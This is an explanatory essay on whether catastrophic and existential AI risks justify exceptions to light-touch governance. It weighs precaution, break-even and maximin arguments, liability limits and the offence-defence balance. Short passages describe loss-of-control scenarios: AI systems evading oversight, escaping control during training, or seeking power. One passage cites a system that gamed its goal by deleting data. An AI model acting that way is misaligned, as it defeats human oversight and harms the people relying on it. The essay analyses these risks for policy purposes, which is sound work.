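# Whether catastrophic and existential risks from AI justify exceptions to light-touch governance

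## What light-touch governance of AI is, and what an exception to it means

Light-touch governance lets companies build and sell new technology without first getting government approval. If a product does harm, existing law, the courts and voluntary standards deal with it afterwards. The United States has governed the commercial internet largely this way since the 1990s, and federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly taken the same approach. An exception is a rule that imposes duties or limits in advance for a named class of severe risks, while everything else stays under the light-touch regime. Exceptions are usually proposed for AI systems that could help someone kill a very large number of people, and for AI systems that their makers might be unable to control. People who accept light-touch governance for chatbots and photo editors still disagree about whether these dangers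 call for a different rule, and about whether such a rule would stay limited to them.

### The light-touch default

The internet precedent comes from the Clinton administration, which published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* in July 1997. Officials then thought online trade might reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. The administration asked governments for a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach", in which private companies would lead and industry would regulate itself wherever appropriate. It argued that needless rules would raise prices and reduce supply, and that business models were changing so fast that a rule, particularly one tied to a specific technology, would probably be out of date by the time a legislature enacted it.

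The officials still gave government the job of protecting competition, intellectual property and privacy, preventing fraud and helping to settle disputes. They thought rigid rules for electronic payments would be premature, but that self-regulation might not be enough in the long run and the state might have to step in to keep payment systems sound. In a directive in the *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents Volume 33, Number 27* (1997), President Clinton told the heads of federal agencies to let the principles guide any future action on electronic commerce.

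In 1997, businesses and consumers worried about contracts, liability, intellectual property, privacy and security. Courts can remedy many such wrongs with money. It is less clear how far the precedent applies to harms that no court could remedy, and much of the argument about AI depends on the answer.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, has argued for turning this practice into a general doctrine called "permissionless innovation". In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a talk he posted on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he defined it as a presumption that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies and ways of doing business. Under this presumption, an invention should go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and people can address any problems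 later.

Thierer rests the doctrine on five claims:

- Innovation matters more than anything else to long-term human well-being.
- Societies learn through trial and error, and by adapting to what goes wrong.
- Constraints on innovation should be a last resort.
- Policy should respond to evidence of concrete potential harm, and fear of worst-case hypotheticals is no substitute for it.
- Flexible remedies after the fact are almost always better than rigid controls beforehand.

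Together, the claims put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Thierer insists that this is not anarchy. The remaining checks he lists in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) include tort suits (claims for compensation for injury), class actions, contract law, consumer protection rules and the power of many agencies to recall products. He also includes "soft law", meaning informal instruments such as industry codes of conduct and best practices that companies negotiate with officials and outside groups.

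In his 2025 testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer also called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety and security of the most capable models, if necessary with more authority and money from Congress. He accepted that Congress might consider new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. The light-touch position in its present form therefore allows some federal rules aimed at AI safety, but excludes a general requirement to obtain permission. The Trump administration has taken a similar position. It wrote in its AI Action Plan, which the Cato Institute quotes, that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and it kept to that approach in its legislative framework of March 2026.

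It is unclear whether the remaining law is adequate. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that ordinary common law applies to AI in a way it never did to internet services, which a statute known as Section 230 shields from many lawsuits. If Ball is right, AI companies under a light-touch regime face more legal exposure than early websites did. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, nobody yet knows how well liability law will work for AI. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the company that trained the model, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user.

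Thierer himself makes an exception. In his 2022 essay he allows the most extreme precautionary controls where the potential harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already meet this test, and he compares them with nuclear and chemical technologies. Because the list uses "or", a catastrophic harm could seem to qualify even if it is improbable. But he also says that critics must prove a risk through proper cost-benefit analysis, and that the vast majority of AI is nothing like a ticking time bomb. His disagreement with many supporters of an exception is therefore about which risks qualify and what proof is needed.

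### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the traditional rival to permissionless innovation. It holds that possible serious harm can justify restrictions before there is proof that the harm will occur. The principle developed in environmental law, and people use the name for requirements that vary widely in strictness.

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle applies only to grave threats and cost-effective measures, and it does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

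The usual text for the strong version of the precautionary principle is the *Wingspread Statement*, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued after a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious or irreversible, and it places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. Applied to AI, it would bar a developer from releasing a model, or perhaps even training one, until the developer had shown the model to be safe. This standard is demanding because computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

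The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, treats the weak and strong versions of the principle as ends of a continuum. He calls the weak versions sensible, even truisms. He rejects the strong version because it gives no guidance. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating unproven risks forbids every available option. Banning a new drug, for example, protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease. Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof is useful in practice because firms then know they must research the risks of what they sell. His reply has some force for AI, where developers hold most of the relevant information, but it is a better argument for making firms investigate than for banning whatever they cannot prove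 harmless.

Sunstein describes several positions between these poles. Under one, people who expose others to a possible risk need only disclose what they know about it. He also suggests matching the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might support further research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls.

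Thierer usually criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle. He describes the principle as holding innovations back until their creators can prove that they will cause no theoretical harm, which is a fair account of Wingspread but not of Rio. Permissionless innovation is much closer to the weak version. Both allow governments to act before harm occurs, but they differ over how much evidence is needed first. Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes the two opposing approaches to AI and argues for one between them. Governments would avoid restrictive rules for now, but they would require companies to report information, would protect whistleblowers, and would hire enough experts to regulate competently later if necessary.

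### Three sizes of risk and two kinds of cause

Most AI failures are ordinary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an AI system that cited a nonexistent discount fare for bereaved passengers. A passenger who relies on such an answer loses some money and can complain or sue, and the company can correct the system. Light-touch governance suits this kind of case best because the damage is small and everyone can learn from it.

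A catastrophic risk is a risk that one event, or a linked series of events, will cause very large harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The most common example is a biological weapon made with an AI model's help. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. This does not show that the models would have enabled novices to succeed. An attacker also needs materials and equipment, and experts have found it hard to say how much of an obstacle these still are.

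Existential risks are more severe than other catastrophic risks because they threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The main AI example is highly capable systems permanently escaping human control. The report describes some experts who find outcomes as bad as extinction plausible, and others who think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report concludes that AI systems at that time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

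These risks differ in cause as well as size. The bioweapon is a case of misuse, in which a person intends the harm and uses the AI system as a tool. In a loss of control, one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. For that to happen, the systems would have to be able to undermine human control, for example by evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities in harmful ways, and people would have to deploy them somewhere that gave them the access and opportunity to do so.

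Misuse and loss of control both vary in severity, so neither matches catastrophic or existential risk alone. Misuse ranges from petty fraud to mass killing. For loss of control, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting it, describes a three-level scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. "Deviations" cause harm without national-level consequences, "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be. On a loose enough definition, the scale includes even a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that people might fail to regain control and still survive, but with a marginal role in the world. A statute aimed at "loss of control" could therefore cover a trivial malfunction or the end of human self-government,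 depending on how its drafters defined the term.

The cause of a risk also affects whether a rule burdens the party responsible for the harm. When someone misuses an AI system, a limit on the developer restrains someone other than the wrongdoer. A developer that loses control of its own system is much closer to being the responsible party.

### What counts as an exception

Exceptions to light-touch governance vary widely in how much they restrict AI developers. A mild one might require developers to publish a safety plan or report serious incidents. A stricter one might require tests before release, or a licence. Winter and Bullock's April 2026 essay, *Radical Optionality*, puts moratoriums on certain kinds of AI research at the far end of the range. People can also support an exception without supporting regulation in general. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*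 (2023), Michael Frank, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that Congress should start with existential risk partly because this would help prevent over-regulation elsewhere.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, offer a way to tell how far a measure departs from normal government. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) they name three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

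- It acts on anticipated harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure need not have all three marks to count as an exception, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider a precautionary measure more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative is available. The alternative they favour is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse. They rate voluntary testing before release as low on the scale, American export controls on AI chips as modest, and licensing regimes and restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as much higher.

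The three marks distinguish measures that public debate tends to treat alike. An emergency order that blocked a model's release because strangers might misuse it would have all three. A licensing law that Congress passed after hearings to prevent misuse would have the first two. A statutory duty to publish a safety plan also acts on anticipated harm, but it barely restricts anyone. The marks are a poor guide to how much a measure burdens developers and users. A legislature could pass a ruinous rule by normal means, so that burden needs its own assessment.

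A legislator usually decides first whether to make an exception at all, since none is needed if ordinary policy can handle the severe risks. If it cannot, the legislator has to decide what evidence is enough to act on and then write a legal definition of catastrophic harm, which sets the exception's purpose. The next decisions are which developers and models to cover and what trigger to use, meaning the measurement, finding or event that puts a specific duty into force. The last are how strong the restraint should be and how to keep the exception from spreading, for example with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress faces all of these choices in 2026. The order can vary because the evidence needed depends on the restraint. Under Sunstein's principle that the response should match the evidence, a legislator can require disclosure on weaker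 evidence than a ban would need.

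## The argument for an exception for catastrophic risks

Supporters of an exception usually accept most of the case for light-touch governance. They think that trial and error has limits, though, and that a few AI risks lie beyond them. Their argument has five steps:

1. Light-touch governance protects people by correcting mistakes after someone has suffered harm.
2. Correction works only if people can repair the damage or compensate the victims, and if society is still in a position to learn from what happened.
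3. Some harms from AI would be too large or too permanent for that.
4. Those harms are likely enough to deserve attention now.
5. Restraint in advance would reduce the danger by more than it costs.

Few opponents of an exception think a lawsuit would help much after an engineered pandemic. They mostly doubt that AI makes such a pandemic much more likely, or that restricting developers would do much to prevent one.

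### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments have usually regulated dangerous technologies after a disaster, often with good results. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which examines how American law could restrict dangerous AI, cites the Federal Aviation Administration and the Dodd-Frank Act. The United States created the first in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon, the deadliest aviation accident up to that time, and Congress passed the second after the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases the losses were terrible but limited, and the country could write better rules and carry on. Mark and Scher argue that there may be no such opportunity after the release of a system that is more intelligent than people and misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

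The size of a harm and its permanence are separate problems. A cyberattack might cost trillions of dollars but leave a banking system that engineers could rebuild. A developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing them, but the model may turn out to be harmless. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a different precaution for each problem. Where a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, he wants them to accept some burden now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later, which he calls an "option". Testing a model for a few weeks before publishing its weights would be an option of this kind, because it delays the release but leaves the developer able to decide against it.

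Irreversibility alone is a weak reason for restraint, because rules can be hard to reverse too. Dean Ball argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that regulation creates path dependency, so an early mistake can set the direction of later policy. The option argument therefore supports short delays and reporting duties better than it supports large permanent institutions.

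### Dean Ball's four reasons

Ball's support for an exception is significant because he dislikes regulation. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and describes himself as a classical liberal who merely tolerates the state. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional in May 2026, he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including laws on algorithmic discrimination and algorithmic pricing, pauses in development, and taxes meant to protect jobs. He makes one exception, for extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system. He thinks AI systems that might help attackers disable hospitals, banks or power plants already exist, and that biological weapons will probably become a real problem soon.

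He gives four reasons for the exception. The simplest is the size of the harm, since it would be better if fewer people died. The second is the purpose of the state. National defence is one of the main reasons to have a government, even for people who want very little government, so protecting the public from mass-casualty attacks is already part of its job. This shows that the government is entitled to act, but not that it should act on AI developers, because it could also defend the public by stockpiling vaccines or securing the power grid.

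Ball's economic reason is that outsiders would bear most of the cost of a catastrophe. He imagines that someone uses a model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He put Anthropic's value at $800 billion. If a court held the company responsible for all the damage, it could pay for at most 16 percent, and probably much less, because much of a technology company's value is the future profit investors expect it to make.

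The gap affects how much the company will spend on safety beforehand. Suppose a precaution would reduce the annual chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent an average of $5 billion of damage a year but save the company at most $0.8 billion a year in expected liability. If the precaution costs $2 billion a year, society gains and the company loses. Stricter liability does not close the gap, because no legal standard can make a company pay more than it has. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from growing.

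Ball slightly overstates his case when he concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such disasters, since most executives would work hard to avoid bankruptcy. A reader commented on the essay that investors and insurers should also offer better terms to AI companies with a reputation for safety. That is plausible for moderate losses, but in a $5 trillion loss, investors can lose only what they have invested and an insurer can pay only what it holds, so neither has a financial reason to care about losses beyond that. The victims can't recover much from the attacker either. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball mocked the idea that the law is adequate because a terrorist who starts a pandemic would be liable for it.

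The reason Ball thinks may matter most is that national security officials will not ignore a commercial product that could serve as a weapon, so the state will get involved whether or not anyone writes a careful law. He points to a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic as an early sign. His great fear is that officials will take control of the most capable systems and keep them from the public. He would rather have sceptics of state power design a narrow role for the government first, with private oversight bodies between it and the companies. This reason can persuade someone who expects the rules to do little for safety. But it depends on a political forecast, and many opponents of an exception expect the opposite, that a narrow law would make it easier for the state to expand its power later.

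### Weighing restraint against the harm

Reasons like Ball's do not settle how much restraint is worth having, a problem that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner took up in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) quotes his definition of a catastrophe as an event that people think very unlikely, but that would cause damage so sudden and enormous that it would seem like a break with everything before it. According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, Posner examined asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism, and argued that all four deserved more attention than they were getting. He thought policymakers could assess these risks with cost-benefit analysis, although he accepted that unknown probabilities make this difficult.

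Small annual probabilities are easy to dismiss. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, recalls that the Army Corps of Engineers had estimated a 0.33 percent annual chance of a flood like the one that struck New Orleans in 2005. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such flood is almost 10 percent.

A break-even calculation avoids some of the difficulty, because it requires no estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. It gives the reduction in risk that a measure must achieve to pay for itself. Suppose that a set of restraints on AI developers costs $10 billion a year, counting both the expense of compliance and the benefits people lose when products arrive late or not at all. Suppose also that the harm to be prevented is Ball's $5 trillion attack. Then:

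$10 billion ÷ $5 trillion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points a year.

The restraints are worth having if they reduce the annual probability of the attack by more than 0.2 percentage points, for example from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent. If the annual risk is 1 percent, the restraints have to eliminate more than a fifth of it. If the annual risk is only 0.1 percent, even perfect restraints would cost more than they save.

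The result also depends heavily on the cost of the restraints. If they slowed AI enough to take $300 billion a year from the American economy, about 1 percent of output, they would have to cut the annual risk by 6 percentage points to break even. Hardly anyone thinks a $5 trillion attack is that likely in a given year. A legislator who finds Ball's example convincing therefore has a good argument for cheap measures such as incident reporting, but a poor one for halting development.

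Such sums are also rough because conventional cost-benefit analysis can break down when several global catastrophes are possible, as the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show in a paper summarised by the American Economic Association. People's willingness to pay to avert one catastrophe depends on how much risk they already face from the others, so evaluating them one at a time can be a mistake.

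### When nobody knows the probabilities

A break-even calculation still requires someone to judge whether a measure would reduce the risk by enough. For a new technology, there may be no sound basis for that judgement. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them.

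Besides the option principle for irreversible harm, Sunstein proposed that regulators should take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) supports this rule on three grounds. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss should count even when it is unlikely. Second, politicians delay precautions when they would bear the burdens now and others would benefit much later. The third ground is the difference between risk and uncertainty, which leads to a rule called maximin.

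A person who follows maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either give you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either give you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, B seems the sensible choice. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might prefer A.

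The example works because it meets three conditions that John Rawls set for the rule. The chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the riskier option. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise people could block any action by imagining a disaster.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". In his example of how maximin can go wrong, a new technology might produce $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would ban it, which is absurd if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss. A society facing many uncertain catastrophes could also spend everything it had on a few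 of them and have nothing left for dangers that were nearly certain.

Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support the same precautions, because the worst case is either fairly probable or so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs their cost. The other two are Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities cannot be assigned to outcomes, and "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are more likely than under a bell curve. His 2024 article concludes by supporting strong protective measures, including for AI, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He accepts that society may then take too many precautions.

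Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, goes further in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants maximin, and prefers meaningful regulation now to waiting for better risk estimates. His version of the rule omits Rawls's condition about gains, but he allows that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers expect the lost benefits to exceed the harms. That concession matters because policies differ in how much they sacrifice. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan sacrifices very little, so maximin supports it even if AI proves enormously beneficial. But a ban on more capable models could sacrifice new medicines and substantial economic growth, in which case Rawls's conditions no longer hold.

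### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a disaster with a tiny probability deserves more weight when that probability is speculative, though most people give it less. He was writing about climate change, but his model applies to any catastrophe whose size has no known limit.

Let C be people's future consumption, with consumption today set at 1, and let Y be the natural logarithm of C, which measures growth. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they are poorer. Weitzman represents this by giving the extra unit a value of C to the power −η, where η is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. The amount that people would give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future is then

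E[M] = β × E[exp(−ηY)],

where E means the average over all possible futures and β is a discount for the passage of time. If Y follows a bell curve whose average and spread are known, the answer is an ordinary finite number.

In reality, nobody knows the spread, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations that include very few disasters. When Weitzman averages over the possible values of the spread, the bell curve becomes a distribution with fat tails. The probability of a collapse then shrinks slowly as the collapse gets deeper, while the value of an extra unit to the survivors grows exponentially. The value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so E[M] is infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem.

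Weitzman limits how much society should spend on prevention by placing a very large but finite value on the survival of civilization. Cost-benefit analysis then depends mainly on that value and on the unlikely extremes, and much less on the moderate outcomes that economists usually study. Weitzman argues that, other things being equal, vagueness about the extremes makes them matter more, so critics are wrong to dismiss a catastrophic probability for lacking a basis in hard science.

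William Nordhaus, who had built some of the standard economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem needs unusually strong assumptions, and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) uses a simpler model to show this. Let α measure aversion to risk, as η does for Weitzman, and let k describe how quickly the probability of near-total ruin shrinks, so that a lower k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite whenever k + 2 − α is positive. With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the sum is 1 and ordinary analysis works. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, it is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. The expected loss is therefore infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

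Nordhaus also objects to treating total ruin as infinitely bad. If an asteroid might hit the Earth and engineers could deflect it for $10 trillion, Weitzman's original assumptions imply that society should pay however small the chance of impact, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus thinks real societies would not do so, and that economists should treat ruin as extremely but not infinitely undesirable. He adds that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect what a government does.

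He then examined historical collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. He concluded that "no loaded gun" had turned up so far, but that other unlikely and severe risks still needed careful attention.

This reply's point about policies applies to AI better than its historical evidence does. A severe risk does not justify a rule that would not reduce it, and that objection applies to any licensing scheme that determined attackers could avoid by using foreign models. The history is much less reassuring, because past wars and depressions provide little evidence about a technology that did not exist then.

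### When the harm is extinction

Including extinction in the break-even calculation greatly changes the result. Posner valued the extinction of humanity at $600 trillion. A hostile review in Mises Daily called this perhaps the greatest unintentional reductio ad absurdum of its kind, but the figure is low by the standards of American government agencies, which in recent years have valued a prevented death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of the 8 billion people now alive would be worth $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations.

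| Harm | Needed annual cut in probability if restraint costs $10 billion a year | If it costs $300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack costing $5 trillion | 1 in 500 | about 1 in 17 |
| Extinction at $600 trillion | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Extinction at $80,000 trillion | 1 in 8 million | about 1 in 270,000 |

Someone who accepts the bottom row can justify very expensive restraint with a very small reduction in risk, which makes many people suspicious of the method. Nobody could measure whether a law had reduced the annual chance of extinction by one in 8 million, so the method would justify nearly any law whose supporters had a coherent story. Nordhaus's asteroid example shows what this reasoning leads to when the value of survival has no limit.

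Restraint could also raise the risk of extinction, because advanced AI might help prevent it, for instance by speeding up vaccine development during an engineered pandemic. If restraint delayed that help and so raised the annual risk by one in 8 million, the benefit in the bottom row would vanish. Both probabilities are tiny, and the calculation doesn't show which effect is larger. Sunstein makes a related point about "miracles", unlikely but enormous benefits that he regards as a mirror image of worst cases.

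Supporters of an existential exception can answer that they are not relying on tiny probabilities. Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its functional equivalent at 10 percent or more. If that risk were spread evenly over a century, it would be about one in 1,000 each year. At Posner's valuation, a restraint costing $10 billion would break even by removing only about a sixtieth of that annual risk. This calculation depends on the 10 percent estimate, however, and critics doubt that such numbers mean anything.

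### Accepting misuse and rejecting loss of control

Ball supports an exception for catastrophic misuse but is sceptical of existential risk, by which he means AI systems that set out to kill or enslave humanity. He gave several reasons in a reply to Congressman Don Beyer beneath his essay. Researchers have made more progress on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, than many of them expected a decade ago. Intelligence is very useful but does not solve every practical problem. Knowledge is also scattered among owners who guard it. A chipmaker, for example, will insist that the AI agents it uses share nothing with its competitors, so people will deliberately limit what each system knows.

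The point about scattered knowledge is a good argument against the scenario of a single all-knowing machine. It is weaker when a developer runs a model on its own computers to do its own research, because no customer is guarding the data. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball also argued that a machine that wanted power would do better to create economic value than to start a war, since businesses have been the most successful conquerors of modern times. He rated the chance of a model turning on humanity as low but not zero.

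Someone can take catastrophic misuse seriously and still doubt that AI will escape human control and end humanity. Misuse requires only a familiar kind of criminal with a better tool, and there is already evidence of what such a tool can do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. The chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary then called bank leaders to an urgent meeting. Their reaction shows that people outside the AI industry took the danger seriously, though it does not prove that the model could have caused a catastrophe. A loss of control severe enough to end humanity would require several further developments that nobody has observed together.

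Yet most of Ball's reasons for an exception apply even more strongly to loss of control. The harm would be greater, defence against it would be just as much the state's responsibility, and a company that helped to end humanity would pay no compensation. His position therefore holds only if loss of control is much less likely than misuse, or if the remedies for it are much worse. Ball seems to believe both. He opposes pauses and bans, and he calls a state monopoly over advanced AI the "ultimate dystopia". He would also have to reject the extinction rows of the break-even table, where even a low risk can easily be enough to justify action.

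Tokson thinks that people can estimate existential risk from AI by dividing it into parts that have precedents, estimating a probability for each part, and multiplying the probabilities. AI systems already outperform people at chess and many other tasks, which gives some indication of whether they will do so generally. Some systems have already pursued the wrong goal, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Humans and invasive animals have driven less capable species extinct. These precedents make the danger harder to dismiss as fantasy, but the analogies are loose, and an error in any part carries through to the final estimate.

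Mark and Scher reject the split on practical grounds. They argue that requiring government approval before a company releases a model and keeping some AI research secret could both reduce the danger from terrorists as well as from misaligned systems. Ball concedes some overlap. He told Beyer that an AI-designed bioweapon could plausibly wipe out humanity, but that he already supported strong biosecurity because of the risk of catastrophic misuse.

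The overlap is smaller where a model never leaves the company that built it. Criminals outside the company cannot misuse such a model unless they steal it, so a law aimed mainly at misuse could concentrate on security and on checks before release. But a model could escape its developer's control during training or internal use, so people who take that possibility seriously will want the law to apply earlier and to cover models that may never be released.

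## The argument that ordinary policy is enough

Opponents of an exception can agree that no court could remedy an engineered pandemic and still want governments to deal with the danger by ordinary means. They would have governments fund vaccines and safer software, enforce existing laws on dangerous products, and fill gaps in those laws. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) cites two people who rarely agree in support of this position. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad uses of AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products. Kapoor and Narayanan go a little further in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of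 control incidents*. They ask policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their AI agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves.

Liability alone is not enough, because a company that causes a $5 trillion disaster cannot pay for it. The strongest case against an exception therefore depends on preventing or limiting disasters without restricting what developers may build and release.

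### How much time restriction would buy

People who want to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands often take the control of nuclear weapons as their model. In their May 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan note that this control required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It could partly succeed because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques are public knowledge, and hostile states can match the best models within months. Groups that worry about global AI risk draw a similar distinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes AI as a general-purpose technology with many private developers, whereas nuclear weapons began inside government.

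Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and the United States already limits their export. Kapoor and Narayanan think this does little to keep dangerous abilities from the public, because the models that anyone can use or download are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license new models and restrict open-weight ones. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the effort, and a country that had neglected its other defences would suffer more harm as a result. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that misuse could kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks a strict regime would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

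Events in 2026 partly support them. Soon after Anthropic withheld Mythos, OpenAI had a model that may have been stronger, according to Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase*. But OpenAI restricted its model too, and an American law would have covered both companies. A better test is how long foreign and open-weight developers take to catch up. A lag of several months could still be valuable if someone used it well.

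The argument is also much more persuasive about misuse than about loss of control. A rule on how a developer tests and contains its own systems does not depend on keeping anything from criminals. Foreign developers could still make the mistakes the rule prevents at home, but the rule would remove one source of danger.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance describes whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help both, since a criminal can exploit a flaw and the software's owner can repair it. Resilience shifts the balance towards defenders whether the attacker uses an American model, a foreign model or none.

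Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is the fuzzer, a program that looks for flaws by feeding unexpected inputs to other software. Fuzzers have been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because security teams paid for much of their development and had fuller access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

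They expect another difficult transition with AI, and think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They want AI-assisted security testing for these institutions and more rewards for experts who report flaws. To guard against biological weapons, they would focus on the steps an attacker must take after getting advice from a model. For example, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic genetic material, and governments could track access to dangerous substances.

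Many people who work in computer security doubt that defenders can move fast enough. Casey Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describes airport computers that still run Windows XP because nobody has updated the software they depend on. An attacker can use AI to test and launch attacks on tens of thousands of targets during a lunch break, but a defender may need a committee's approval and next year's budget to change one system. The Hindustan Times article reports that, according to the security firm Palo Alto Networks, the fastest quarter of attackers in 2025 needed just over an hour to steal data after entering a system, down from almost five hours in 2024. A typical firm may take days to notice. The gap between an hour and several days is too large to dismiss just because security firms profit from alarm.

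How much a short restriction helps also depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need six months to repair them. If criminals get the model on the same day as the hospitals, they have six months in which to attack. If the hospitals get it four months earlier, the criminals have only two. But if the repairs take five years, the same head start shortens the dangerous period only from 60 months to 56, or by about 7 percent. Restriction and resilience therefore work best together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point when they say that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

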